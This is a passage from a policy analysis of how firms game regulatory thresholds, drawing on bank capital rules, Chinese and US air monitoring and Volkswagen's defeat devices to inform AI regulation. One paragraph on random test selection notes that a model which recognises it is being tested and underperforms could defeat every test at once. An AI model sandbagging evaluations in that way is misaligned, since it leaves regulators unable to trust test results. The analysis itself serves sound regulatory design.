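A naive designer studies data from before the rule existed, finds that x equals η, and sets β to 1. Agents respond, the data become less informative, and the designer re-estimates. This process can settle at a fixed point, where the weight is right for the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik prove that the designer does better by committing to a weight below the fixed point. The table uses their numerical example, in which ability and gaming ability have equal variance and are independent. The errors follow from their formula if the designer corrects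 for average manipulation.

| Policy | Weight on the reading | Average squared error, as a share of the variation in true levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reading | 0 | 1.00 |
| Naive | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best committed weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Taking the readings at face value is no better here than ignoring them. Most of the improvement comes from allowing for manipulation at all, and committing to a weight below the fixed point adds a smaller gain. This works because the fixed-point weight is already the most accurate for the data as they stand, so lowering it slightly loses almost no accuracy and reduces manipulation.

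The commitment is hard to keep. Once agents have responded to a weight of 0.59, the data are better, and a regression on them would give a weight of 0.74. A regulator free to adopt the new weight would bring the manipulation back, which is a reason to fix the weight in legislation. Commitment also changes how to test over time. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an employer who keeps a worker on probation while a bad worker can fake good results. Deterring manipulation limits how intensively the employer can test. An employer who can commit keeps the test the same throughout, even when almost certain whether the worker is good.

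In Frankel and Kartik's model, manipulation destroys information only because developers differ in their ability to game the measure and the regulator cannot observe those differences. If every developer understated its readings by the same known amount, the regulator would correct for it. Learning which companies game their results is therefore valuable. The problem is harder when there is a single approval threshold. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, information is lost even though everyone knows the cost of falsification, because different companies can present the same reading.

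The advice to use a lower weight has an exception that may matter for AI. Developers with the most dangerous models have the most to hide. If they understate their readings the most, the readings bunch together, and a small difference between two companies' readings can reflect a large real difference. The best weight can then exceed the naive value of 1 if the scope for manipulation is small, though it is still below the fixed point.

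### Effort moves to what the rule measures

A company can respond to a measure without falsifying anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, study an agent who divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. When working on one task makes it harder to work on another, a stronger reward for the first draws effort away from the second. An employer who cares about both may do best with weak incentives on both, even if it can measure one of them well. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even where good measures of output exist.

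Suppose an AI rule depends on a model's score on a biology test. The developer has a fixed number of safety staff, who can either remove dangerous biology from its training data, which lowers the score, or secure its internal models against theft, which no test measures. Each person it moves from security to the data work lowers the score but raises the danger from theft. An inspector would find nothing false in the lower score, because the danger from biology really has fallen.

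Raising k does not help with this problem, because there is no falsification to deter. Lowering B helps, since a smaller benefit from the measured task draws less effort away from the others. The government can also measure more tasks or directly require a minimum level of security. Parsimony, which Raso and colleagues recommend for monitoring rivers, is riskier when the monitored party can shift its effort toward the few things measured.

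### Secret and random rules

If companies concentrate on what they know a regulator will measure, the regulator could keep its measures secret. Jeremy Bentham argued as early as 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict the questions. Critics of English hospital targets made the same case in 2004, after hospitals had gamed published performance indicators.

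Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, test the idea in a model with two tasks. The employer wants balanced effort, but only the agent knows which task is easier for it. Under published weights, the agent games the scheme by favouring the easier task. Even letting the agent choose among several published linear schemes cannot get both types of agent to work on both tasks. The employer instead commits to a random draw between two pay schedules, one rewarding the first task more and the other the second. The agent must choose its effort before the draw, so an agent that dislikes risk protects itself by working on both tasks.

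Secrecy exposes the agent to more risk, and the employer has to pay it to bear that risk. A published scheme is better if the agent has no private information or is not risk-averse enough, or if the employer cares too little about balance between the tasks. The random scheme is strictly better when, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when it is very risk-averse and measurement errors are small. A large AI developer with ample capital may not much mind the risk of one bad draw, which would weaken this argument for secrecy in AI regulation.

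In the threshold model, choosing tests at random also reduces manipulation by a company that is indifferent to risk. Suppose the government has five tests and will run one, chosen at random after the developer submits its model. Falsifying a test costs 1 per unit and improves the chance of escape by only a fifth, so the developer would spend at most a fifth of B on it. The manipulation margin drops from 10 to 2, the same as if the government had run all five. This holds only if the developer must falsify each test separately. A model that recognises testing in general and underperforms would defeat all five at once.

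The trigger itself can also be random. If the government draws it uniformly from between 80 and 100, a developer that lowers its reading by one unit improves its chance of escaping the rule by 5 percentage points. That improvement is worth 0.5 but the manipulation costs 1, so nobody manipulates. For this to work in general, the range has to be wider than the manipulation margin. The random trigger works like the sloping burden and has the same flaw, since a harmless developer at 95 has a 75% chance of falling under the rule. The theoretical support is mixed. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Braverman and Garg that favours random decisions against manipulation, while *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) cites a result by Sher that randomising has no value under some conditions.

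There are strong objections to keeping a trigger secret. Two developers with identical models could be treated differently, and neither would have the advance notice of its obligations that an adaptive policy is meant to give. A company that doesn't know the trigger cannot plan a training run costing billions, or hire the safety staff it will need, so the rule takes longer to have an effect once it applies. Officials could also use the secrecy to favour a company or to change the trigger after seeing the results.

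The government can keep less secret and still get most of the benefit. It can publish the trigger, the dangers it tests for and the consequences, and withhold the questions, the choice of test and the date. Students likewise know the syllabus and the pass mark but not the exam questions, and few call that unfair. If a government wants a random trigger, it can deposit the number with a court before testing starts so that nobody can change it afterwards.

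### Market prices that anticipate the response

Market prices seem hard to manipulate, because no single company sets them and traders who are wrong lose money. American bank supervisors already look at the prices of bank shares and debt, and some economists have proposed requiring banks to issue debt partly so that supervisors can watch its price.

Prices have a different flaw. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows that a price reflects what traders expect to happen, including what they expect a regulator to do. Suppose the regulator wants to rescue any bank whose underlying value is below 50, and a rescue adds 10. If traders expect a rescue, a bank worth 45 trades at 55, the same price as a healthy bank worth 55, so the regulator cannot tell from the price which bank needs rescuing. The same problem affects every bank with an underlying value between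 40 and 60, the range where the decision is difficult.

The supervisor can solve this problem with information of its own. Banks that share a price differ by at least 10 in underlying value, so the supervisor could tell them apart with an examination accurate to within 5 either way. With a less accurate examination, it cannot carry out its preferred policy. With a much less accurate one, no price is consistent with what traders expect, and trading may break down. A regulator can therefore use market prices to add to its own information, but not to replace it.

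The problem arises when the expected intervention raises a weak bank's price toward that of a safe bank. If the supervisor would instead close a weak bank and sell its assets cheaply, the expected intervention lowers the price further, and the supervisor can infer the bank's condition perfectly from the price.

An AI developer's share price is likely to be an ambiguous signpost. More capable models probably make a developer more valuable, but a safety rule would make it less valuable, so a developer about to cross the danger line could have the same share price as a weaker rival that faces no rule. A prediction market in AI disasters would have a similar problem. Suppose traders would pay 20 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an AI-enabled attack occurs, but only 5 cents if the government brings in a rule, and the government promises to act when the price passes 10 cents. Neither price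 matches what the contract is worth, because the government would act at 20 cents, which lowers the value to 5, and wouldn't act at 5 cents, which leaves the value at 20. A published expert forecast has the same problem if the forecasters take the government's reaction into account.

Bond and colleagues consider several remedies. Watching the prices of both shares and debt, or publishing the supervisor's own findings, removes some mistaken outcomes but does not help a supervisor that knows too little. A separate security that pays out if the supervisor intervenes can help by showing how much of the price reflects the expected intervention. Committing in advance to act at a given price, as an automatic trigger would, does not solve the problem.

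### When a company will report itself

Some signposts, such as serious incidents and results from unreleased models, reach the government only if the developer reports them. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add self-reporting to the economic model of law enforcement. A company that cares only about money reports if

cost of reporting < chance of detection × penalty for concealment.

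If reporting costs $2 million and the authorities would otherwise find out 10% of the time, the penalty must exceed $20 million. Raising the chance of detection to 25% lowers that threshold to $8 million.

Kaplow and Shavell find two advantages in a scheme that meets this condition. The authorities save money because they don't have to detect the companies that come forward, and those companies face a definite sanction instead of an uncertain one. A company with a 10% chance of a $20 million penalty has an expected loss of $2 million. If the government charges it slightly less than that for reporting, the company is better off, and the deterrent against the original harm is almost unchanged.

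The cost of reporting an incident includes the cost of any rule the report triggers. If the same incident report would trigger a rule that costs the developer $50 million, reporting costs $52 million in total, and at 10% detection the penalty for not reporting must exceed $520 million. A government that uses incident reports as triggers therefore makes them harder to obtain. It could counter this by having a report trigger only an inquiry and basing the rule on the inquiry's findings, or by applying the rule to all developers, so that the reporting company bears no special burden.

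A cap on penalties limits which incidents companies will report. With a maximum penalty of $1 million and a 10% chance of detection, a company gains by concealing anything that would cost more than $100,000 to report. The company acts on its own estimate of that chance, which audits may or may not change.

The probability of detection times the penalty also helps set k in the threshold model. If the penalty grows with the size of the lie, it raises the cost of each unit of misreporting. If the penalty is flat, it acts as a fixed cost, so deterring a developer that would gain 10 from hiding takes an expected penalty above 10, however close the developer is to the trigger.

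The condition applies only to what a company already knows. A developer that never tests an internal model, or keeps no logs of how customers use it, has nothing to conceal and so faces no penalty. Heavier penalties for concealment make this ignorance more attractive, so rules that require reporting also need to require testing and monitoring.

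## Gaming of thresholds in bank regulation

Bank regulators have attached costly rules to numerical thresholds for decades, and banks calculate most of the numbers that are compared with those thresholds. Supervisors' records cover hundreds of banks over many years, so economists can check how far banks go to stay on the favourable side of a threshold.

Most of these thresholds affect how much capital a bank needs. Capital is funding from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Regulators set the minimum as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Banks generally find capital more expensive than borrowing, so they gain from a lower requirement.

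### Year-end scores for the largest banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, scores large banks each year on how much damage their failure would do to the global financial system. A bank's score is a weighted average of its share of world activity on a dozen or so indicators, including its total exposures, its dealings with other financial firms and its derivatives contracts. A bank that scores 130 basis points (1.3%) or more becomes a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB. It needs extra capital of at least 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and this requirement rises by at least half a percentage point for each further 100 basis points in its score.

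In the years that economists have studied most closely, 10 of the 12 indicators, with nearly 87% of the weight, used figures from the last day of the bank's financial year. A bank could therefore lower its score by shrinking some of its business in late December and rebuilding it in January. This practice, known as window dressing, games the timing of the measurement, while every figure the bank reports is accurate.

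In *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (2018), Behn, Mangiante and colleagues used the quarterly accounts of 97 euro area banks to estimate their G-SIB scores between the official dates. In the last quarter of the year, scores fell by about 2 basis points at banks that did not have to report a score, by 5.5 at banks that did, and by 14 at G-SIBs, though the sample included only eight of these. Among reporting banks, those that had been close to a threshold the year before cut their scores more.

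Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, tested whether such falls were large enough to change what regulators did by comparing the official year-end scores of EU banks with estimates for the quarters on either side. Between 2014 and 2020, up to 13 banks would have faced higher capital requirements without the year-end fall. Three of them avoided G-SIB status in at least one year, and the other ten landed in a lower band. Together they saved more than €31 billion of capital a year. Several fell below the same threshold every December and were back above it by the end of March.

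Part of this result comes from comparing official scores with estimated ones. When Garcia and colleagues used estimates for the year-end as well, the number of banks that would have moved up a band fell from 13 to nine. Each score is a share of a world total, and data for banks outside the EU existed only at year-end. If those banks also shrank in December, the estimates overstate EU banks' scores in other quarters. Even if world totals dropped by 15% in the last quarter, five banks would still have moved up a band. The true effect could also be larger than the main estimate, because banks window-dress at the end of other quarters too, which lowers the scores used for comparison.

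Banks also shrink in December for reasons unrelated to the score. Customers want cash, and some taxes and deposit insurance fees depend on year-end figures. But Garcia and colleagues found that G-SIBs short of capital shrank more than other G-SIBs. G-SIBs whose national capital requirement was already at least as high as the global one behaved like ordinary reporting banks, since a lower score would not have reduced the capital they needed. Seasonal causes would not explain either pattern.

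The best test of whether the capital rule caused banks' year-end cuts is *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024). It covers 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022, including several years before the rule took effect in 2016. In those years, banks near a threshold and banks far from one cut their derivatives business at year-end by broadly similar amounts. Once the rule applied, banks near a threshold cut significantly more. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end fall in derivatives to the rule. That half amounts to contracts with a face value of €30 trillion. Treating the whole fall as evasion would therefore overstate the rule's effect by a factor of about two. They found weaker evidence for repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds or other securities.

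### Averages instead of snapshots

In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed scoring banks on averages over the year. The Committee consulted on averaging month-end, quarter-end or daily figures and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*.

Suppose a bank scores 140 basis points for most of the year and can cut its score to 120 by giving up some business. If regulators look only at the last day of the year, the bank can escape the G-SIB rules by staying at 120 for a few days. If they use a daily average, it has to stay at 120 for more than half the year, so gaming the rules costs it months of income from that business instead of days.

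Some evidence suggests that averaging reduces window dressing. A 1992 study by Allen and Saunders, which Garcia and colleagues cite, found that much of the window dressing of American capital ratios disappeared when regulators made more use of quarterly averages. A later comparison concerns the leverage ratio, which limits borrowing without weighting assets by risk. Naylor and colleagues report that EU banks, which could calculate the ratio from quarter-end figures, withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks whose regulators required daily averages.

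Three financial industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, objected in the consultation that the change did not rest on robust evidence of window dressing. In the United States, banking agencies proposed a wider package of capital changes on 19 March 2026, according to a summary on Columbia Law School's blog. The consultancy Onepoint, in *Basel III Endgame*, expects the package to charge the largest banks for their repo business throughout the year, so they would no longer gain by cutting it in December.

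For AI, a government could copy the continuous measurement but probably shouldn't average the results. A large bank is a danger to the financial system all year, so its average size is what matters. An AI model that is dangerous for one month can do harm in that month, and averaging it with weaker versions would hide the danger. A rule on capability would work better if it used the highest reading over the period, including readings from models used internally.

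### Staying below a size threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis, imposed extra rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and stricter ones on those above $50 billion. The asset figures come from the banks' own accounts, which auditors and examiners check. Without such thresholds, the number of banks would decline smoothly as size increases. Unusually many banks just below $10 billion and unusually few just above it, a pattern known as bunching, suggests that some are limiting their growth to avoid the extra rules.

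Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, use the distortion to estimate what the rules cost banks. As an invented example, suppose banks that would otherwise have grown to between $10 billion and $11 billion stop at $10 billion, while banks that would have grown beyond $11 billion still do. A bank that would have grown to exactly $11 billion must then find stopping and growing about equally good. If stopping costs it $8 million a year in lost profit, complying with the rules must also cost it about $8 million a year. In terms of the threshold model, Alvero, Ando and Xiao observe the manipulation margin and infer the benefit of staying below the trigger.

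A study of bunching, in which banks keep their size just below a regulatory threshold, found that the Dodd-Frank rules cost banks a substantial amount, but significantly less than the banks' own estimates. Banks have an obvious reason to exaggerate these costs. The two figures may also measure somewhat different things, because bunching describes only banks near a threshold, and a bank that expects to outgrow the threshold soon has little reason to stay below it. Even so, governments have good reason not to rely on developers' own figures for what an AI rule would cost them.

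Whether a bank that stays at $9.9 billion is gaming the rule depends on whether it has reduced the danger the rule is meant to address. If regulators are stricter with larger banks because their failures do more damage, a bank that turns down new business to stay small has reduced the damage it could do. The extra capital requirement for G-SIBs is partly meant to encourage this response by discouraging banks from becoming more important to the financial system. By contrast, a bank is gaming the rule if it sells loans just before the measuring date and buys them back afterwards, or moves them to a vehicle outside its accounts while still bearing the risk.

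In a case between these two, ten banks with $9 billion each may all make the same bet on property prices. Each has really stayed small, so none faces the stricter rules, but together they could cause as much trouble as one bank with $90 billion. Bunching data look the same in all three cases, so a supervisor has to find out where the assets went to tell them apart.

### Banks' own risk models

A bank's size is easier to audit than the risk of its loans. Since the 2000s, regulators have also let large banks estimate that risk with their own statistical models. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts that probability into a capital requirement. There is no single threshold, and each reduction in the estimate lowers the amount of capital the bank must hold.

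Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used data on individual loans to study the introduction of this system in Germany. They could detect understated risk because predicted default rates can later be checked against actual ones. Banks systematically underreported risk, and those with more to gain did so more. In a 2016 version of the paper, they put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For a bank that predicted 2% of its loans would default, a gap of that size would mean 25% to 50% more defaults than predicted.

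Banks could have underestimated defaults without gaming their models, because the German economy shrank sharply in 2009 and a model fitted to better years would have predicted too few. But the recession does not explain why the error was larger where banks benefited more from it. The 2016 version adds that banks charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based system, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than they reported.

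AI regulators could make a similar comparison. A company may tell a government that its model is poor at a dangerous task while telling customers or investors that it is excellent at closely related work. Both statements might be true, but the difference would justify an inspection.

Banks use models for their trading business as well. A bank reports its value at risk, often the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100, and must hold more capital if the figure is higher. Supervisors can check the figure by counting breaches, the days on which losses exceeded the reported level. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that a bank had substantially more breaches in the quarter after its capital fell. The paper's 2014 draft reported that a fall in capital of one standard deviation tripled the number of breaches.

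Market turmoil could produce this pattern without dishonesty, because it reduces capital and makes models based on calmer periods fail at the same time. Underreporting was most frequent when the whole financial system was under stress, which fits both explanations. To separate them, Begley and colleagues used the fact that the Basel penalty for breaches rises in steps, so the expected benefit of underreporting differs sharply between banks with similar records. The results support a causal link between saving capital and underreporting.

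A bank can lower its reported risk without entering a false number, by choosing a simulation method that gives a smaller figure or by fitting its model to a calmer historical period. An examiner who checks only the calculation will find it correct. This gaming by selection resembles an AI developer's choice of which test to run and how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities.

### Triggers that fired late or not at all

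Some bank thresholds failed even though the reported numbers were largely accurate. Since 1991, US regulators have had to take "prompt corrective action" when a bank's capital falls below set levels, starting with measures such as limits on dividends and growth. If tangible equity falls to 2% of assets, they normally have to close the bank or take control of it within 90 days. The law was meant to make regulators act while the bank still had enough capital to cover its losses.

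In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed how this had worked during the financial crisis. More than 300 insured banks had failed since 2007, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the deposit insurance fund. According to American Banker's *GAO*, a news report on the review, banks that failed after going through the process cost the fund almost as much as failed banks that had not gone through it. The GAO attributed this to capital being a lagging indicator. Bad loans, falling earnings and poor management usually appear first, and by the time they reduce capital, it may be too late to save the bank.

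The comparison covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any banks that raised capital in time because of the threat of intervention. Banks also have some influence over the lag, because they decide when to recognise that a loan has gone bad.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without reaching a capital trigger. It had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value as rates rose. The bank carried most of them at cost because it classified them as investments it would hold to maturity. At the end of 2022, it reported capital of about 12% of risk-weighted assets, well above the 6.5% that US rules required of a "well capitalised" bank. The unrealised losses on the bonds carried at cost were about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's total equity of $16 billion. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next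 morning.

The accounting rules allowed this treatment, and other banks used it more as rates rose. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024) reports that US banks reclassified $1 trillion of securities, which softened the effect of rising rates on their reported capital. Banks hedged the interest-rate risk on only 6% of US banking assets with derivatives, and even heavy users of derivatives left most of their assets unhedged. Reclassifying a bond changes the reported capital but not the loss, so it is close to pure gaming even where it is legal.

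The same problem arose at Credit Suisse with a trigger written into a contract. A contingent convertible bond pays interest like an ordinary bond until a stated event occurs. The issuing bank then converts it into shares or writes it off, which strengthens the bank without public money. Credit Suisse's bonds had two kinds of trigger. One applied automatically if the bank's core capital ratio fell below a set level, at most 7%. The other, a "viability event", depended on a decision by the Swiss regulator, FINMA, or on emergency public support.

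At the end of 2022, Credit Suisse's capital ratio was 14.1%, about twice the highest automatic trigger. But customers had withdrawn more than 100 billion francs in the last quarter alone, and a capital ratio does not measure whether customers still trust a bank. In March 2023, the government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, and FINMA ordered the bank to write off all 16.5 billion francs of the bonds.

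Bondholders sued, and in October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court annulled the write-off order. The court found that the contractual event had not occurred, because the bank still met its capital requirements, and that part of the emergency ordinance behind the order was unconstitutional (JURIST, *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful*, 2025). Martino, Perotti and Vos (2026) point out that the write-off had prevented a messy default and made the merger easier.

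FINMA appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, where the case was still pending in late October 2026. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court had just reversed a lower court in a related case about bonuses the government had cancelled at Credit Suisse, but that ruling does not decide the bond case. Bondholders have had less success in the United States, where an appeals court in New York rejected their suit against Switzerland in July 2026, according to Frank's *CS-Übernahme* (2026).

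### Automatic and discretionary triggers

The main argument for automatic triggers is that officials who see a problem may put off acting on it. Congress created prompt corrective action because regulators in the 1980s had let insolvent savings institutions stay open while their losses grew. In 2011, the European Banking Authority told large banks to raise their capital ratios. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues found in *Supranational rules, national discretion* that banks substantially inflated their reported capital by changing the adjustments used to calculate it, without a matching increase in equity or a reduction in risk. The extent varied widely between countries, which suggests that some national authorities were also lenient with their own banks. A government that sees its AI developers as national champions might be tempted to do the same.

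Discretion lets officials respond to dangers the rule doesn't cover. It also makes gaming less rewarding. A bank that lowers its score to 129 basis points every December gains nothing if supervisors notice the pattern and treat it as a G-SIB anyway. Basel's rules permit this in exceptional cases, and Garcia and colleagues argue that their results show the value of such judgement.

But supervisors have to use the power. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank concluded that its staff had identified weaknesses but not done enough to make the bank fix them. In the Swiss case, officials did act on their judgement, but a court held two and a half years later that they had lacked the legal grounds. An automatic trigger at 7% would have been lawful but useless, since the Swiss bank never came near it.

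The law could combine a fixed trigger with official discretion. Officials would have to act once a company crossed the trigger, with no power to waive it, but they could act earlier on grounds listed in advance. For AI, the automatic step could be a mild one, such as an independent examination. The grounds for acting earlier could include a suspicious gap between versions of a model or a refusal to share test records.

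This arrangement makes a company's obligations somewhat less predictable, and political pressure could still stop officials from acting early. The automatic trigger limits the damage from that pressure only if it takes effect early enough to leave time for a response, and the capital triggers in prompt corrective action often took effect too late.

### From many banks to a few AI developers

Nearly all of this evidence depends on having many firms to compare. Researchers can detect bunching only by comparing it with a smooth distribution of other banks. Naylor and colleagues could separate the rule's effect from seasonal changes because some banks were near a threshold and others were not. Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, and they release a few major models a year, so a single reading just below a trigger could easily be chance.

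Even the banking estimates are imprecise when they concern small groups. Garcia and colleagues had more than 3,000 quarterly observations from 166 banks, but only 13 of those banks were G-SIBs at any point in the period. They estimate that the year-end fall was 12 basis points larger at G-SIBs, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 24.

Value at risk shows how hard it is to judge a firm by its own record. An honest bank with an accurate model should average 2.5 breaches in a year of 250 trading days. If breaches are independent, it will have five or more by chance in about 11% of years. A bank whose true breach rate is twice as high will have fewer than five in about 44% of years. Supervisors therefore often flag accurate models and miss inaccurate ones, even with a new result every trading day. An AI developer that reports a low risk of catastrophic misuse has no comparable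 record to check, because the event it is predicting may never have happened.

It is also hard to infer intent from statistics. A year-end dip may follow an order from the board, a trader's habit or a customer's request, and the bank's accounts look the same in each case. To prove a motive, an investigator needs emails, minutes or witnesses. Averaging makes that proof unnecessary, because it removes the benefit of a temporary dip whatever the reason for it. A rule for a few AI developers would also need to work whatever the motive. The regulator would need measurements taken at times the company does not choose, and access to the records behind them, because it can't wait for a pattern to emerge across hundreds of firms.

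## Gaming of thresholds in pollution control

Pollution drifts away from its source, so people with no connection to the polluter can measure it too, whereas bank supervisors mostly check a bank's figures against other figures from the same bank. Researchers have checked official pollution readings using satellites, road tests and air samples, and found some large differences.

### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

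In the 2000s, China judged city officials partly on how many "blue-sky days" their cities had, when an air pollution index stayed below 100. Later in the decade, a city earned full marks for air quality if more than 85% of its days qualified. The cities collected and reported the readings themselves.

Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested ten years of daily records from 113 cities for signs of manipulation. They focused on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, which caused about 74% of the failed days. Cities cannot control their air pollution precisely, so in honest records, days just over the limit should be about as common as days just under it. In 61 cities, 55% of those tested, the number of days dropped abruptly just above the limit. Chance would produce that result in about 5% of cities. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether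 a day qualified, showed no such pattern.

A city can also gain blue-sky days by closing factories for a few weeks. Ghanem and Zhang do not count this as manipulation because it makes the air cleaner. They argue that it would cause a gradual pile-up of days below the limit instead of a sudden drop. Their test misses a city that subtracts the same amount from every reading, because this shifts the whole distribution without leaving a gap. They had no independent measurements for most cities and call their evidence suggestive.

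Better evidence came from about 2012, when the central government began connecting city monitors to a national network that received their readings in real time. The US embassy in Beijing had been publishing its own hourly readings since 2008, and they were typically higher than the official ones, which made the public doubt the official data. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared official readings at 654 stations in 123 cities before and after the stations joined the network. The instruments for PM10 stayed the same, but reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35% of the average level after the switch. Satellite measurements of haze over the same stations showed no jump, and neither did American monitors in five cities, so the rise came from the change in reporting rather than from more pollution.

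Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities and found a statistically significant jump in 33. Poorer cities and cities with dirtier air had underreported more. An average jump this large is hard to explain if officials altered readings only on days that narrowly missed the limit, so the gaps that Ghanem and Zhang found probably reflect only part of the manipulation.

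The cities had some choice over when to switch, and a city could have hidden its earlier underreporting by switching as pollution was falling for the season. In the 84 cities that waited for the official deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. Another 49 cities stopped reporting PM10 for more than two months before they switched, which makes each city's before-and-after comparison unreliable.

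### Tampering with automatic monitors

Under the new system, officials could no longer drop the worst hours before sending in their data, but they could still interfere with the instruments. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police in Xi'an arrested five environmental officials for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors. In Linfen, people blocked the inlets, sprayed water on the sensors and blew air at them with electric fans. Yang (2026), in a conference discussion of *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, says this lowered the readings by 30% to 50%. The authorities detained 16 people, including staff of the private company that maintained the monitors.

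Private companies had taken over that work in late 2016, when the central government removed about 1,500 stations from local control and divided them among six firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026), the study that Yang discusses, found that cities then gave a disproportionate share of their other contracts to whichever firm ran their monitors. Only cities whose leaders were young enough for promotion did this. After a city signed such a contract, its ground readings fell but satellite readings did not. By a rough estimate, the contracts undid 65% to 130% of the reform's benefits in those cities.

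Yang points out that a city might hire the same firm because it is convenient or cheap. The satellite readings also average over areas about 10 kilometres wide, so if a city moved pollution a few kilometres away from its monitor, the ground reading would fall and the satellite reading would stay the same, without anyone tampering with the instrument. Even if the firms did collude, a city now had to pay for manipulation with contracts, whereas local officials could previously do it for nothing. In the threshold model, the reform had raised the cost of gaming, k, but not enough to stop it.

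Axbard and Deng (2024) found in *Informed Enforcement* that better pollution monitoring in China also led officials to enforce the rules more against local firms and reduced total pollution.

### Monitoring one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particles in the air, and a county that exceeds them faces costly rules for its factories. To save money, the EPA has let many stations sample the air only every sixth day. It publishes the sampling dates a year ahead, and local governments have gamed this schedule.

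*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to examine pollution on the other five days. Near 1,193 stations, from 2001 to 2013, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

Few things other than the monitoring calendar follow a six-day cycle, so little else could explain the gap. Zou also found no gap around stations that took samples every day. At 490 stations that closed during the study, the gap disappeared after closure because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. A single satellite measures the whole column of air at about 10:30 in the morning, so its reading for any one place is rough. The 1.6% gap is detectable only because the study averages over many stations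 and years.

Satellite data don't show who cut pollution. Factories would find it hard to coordinate, and they rarely see last month's readings. Local governments do see them, and on monitored days they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it can explain only part of the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days.

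Every reading in this case was accurate, because the air really was cleaner on the days when it was sampled. Daily sampling would have been a cheap remedy. By the EPA's 1993 figures, a station cost about $21,000 a year to run on the six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily sampling, so switching the roughly 600 stations on the six-day schedule would have cost an extra $12 million a year nationwide. Even sampling every third day seems to have removed most of the gap in pollution between sampled and unsampled days, which fell below 0.3% and was no longer statistically significant.

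### Monitors that go offline

Daily monitoring still leaves a gap if the monitor is allowed to miss days. US rules typically let a monitor miss up to 25% of its required readings each quarter, and federal regulators ignore the missing days. In September 2013, a monitor in Jersey City stopped for 13 days, during which officials deliberately closed lanes to a nearby bridge and caused huge traffic jams. The EPA blamed the outage on an equipment malfunction.

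Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether local governments routinely skip monitoring when they expect high pollution, using the public alerts that governments issue when they forecast bad air. Over seven years with 21 alerts, the Jersey City monitor was a third less likely to record data on an alert day. The same test on 1,359 monitors across the country found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor was 64% more likely to show a suspicious pattern if its county was already breaking the limits.

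With so few alerts per monitor, some monitors will look suspicious by chance, so Mu and colleagues reran the test on randomly chosen dates and corrected for the large number of monitors. EPA officials suggested that local agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for high pollution. But maintenance done in preparation should finish before an alert, and these monitors were off during the alerts.

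A regulator can remove the benefit of a missing reading by estimating its value. Mu and colleagues estimated missing values from other monitors within 20 miles, but could do this for only 39% of them. An AI regulator would have few comparable models to estimate from, so it might do better with a blunter rule that treats a missing test result as one above the trigger. A developer whose test failed to produce a result for an innocent reason could avoid this by running the test again.

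### Volkswagen

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests than on the road. US regulators tested cars in a laboratory, running the wheels on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The engine software checked the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. If these matched the official test, the software switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

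Volkswagen began selling these cars in the United States in 2008. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on public roads. The research group they were working for, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, though both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road conditions alone could not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

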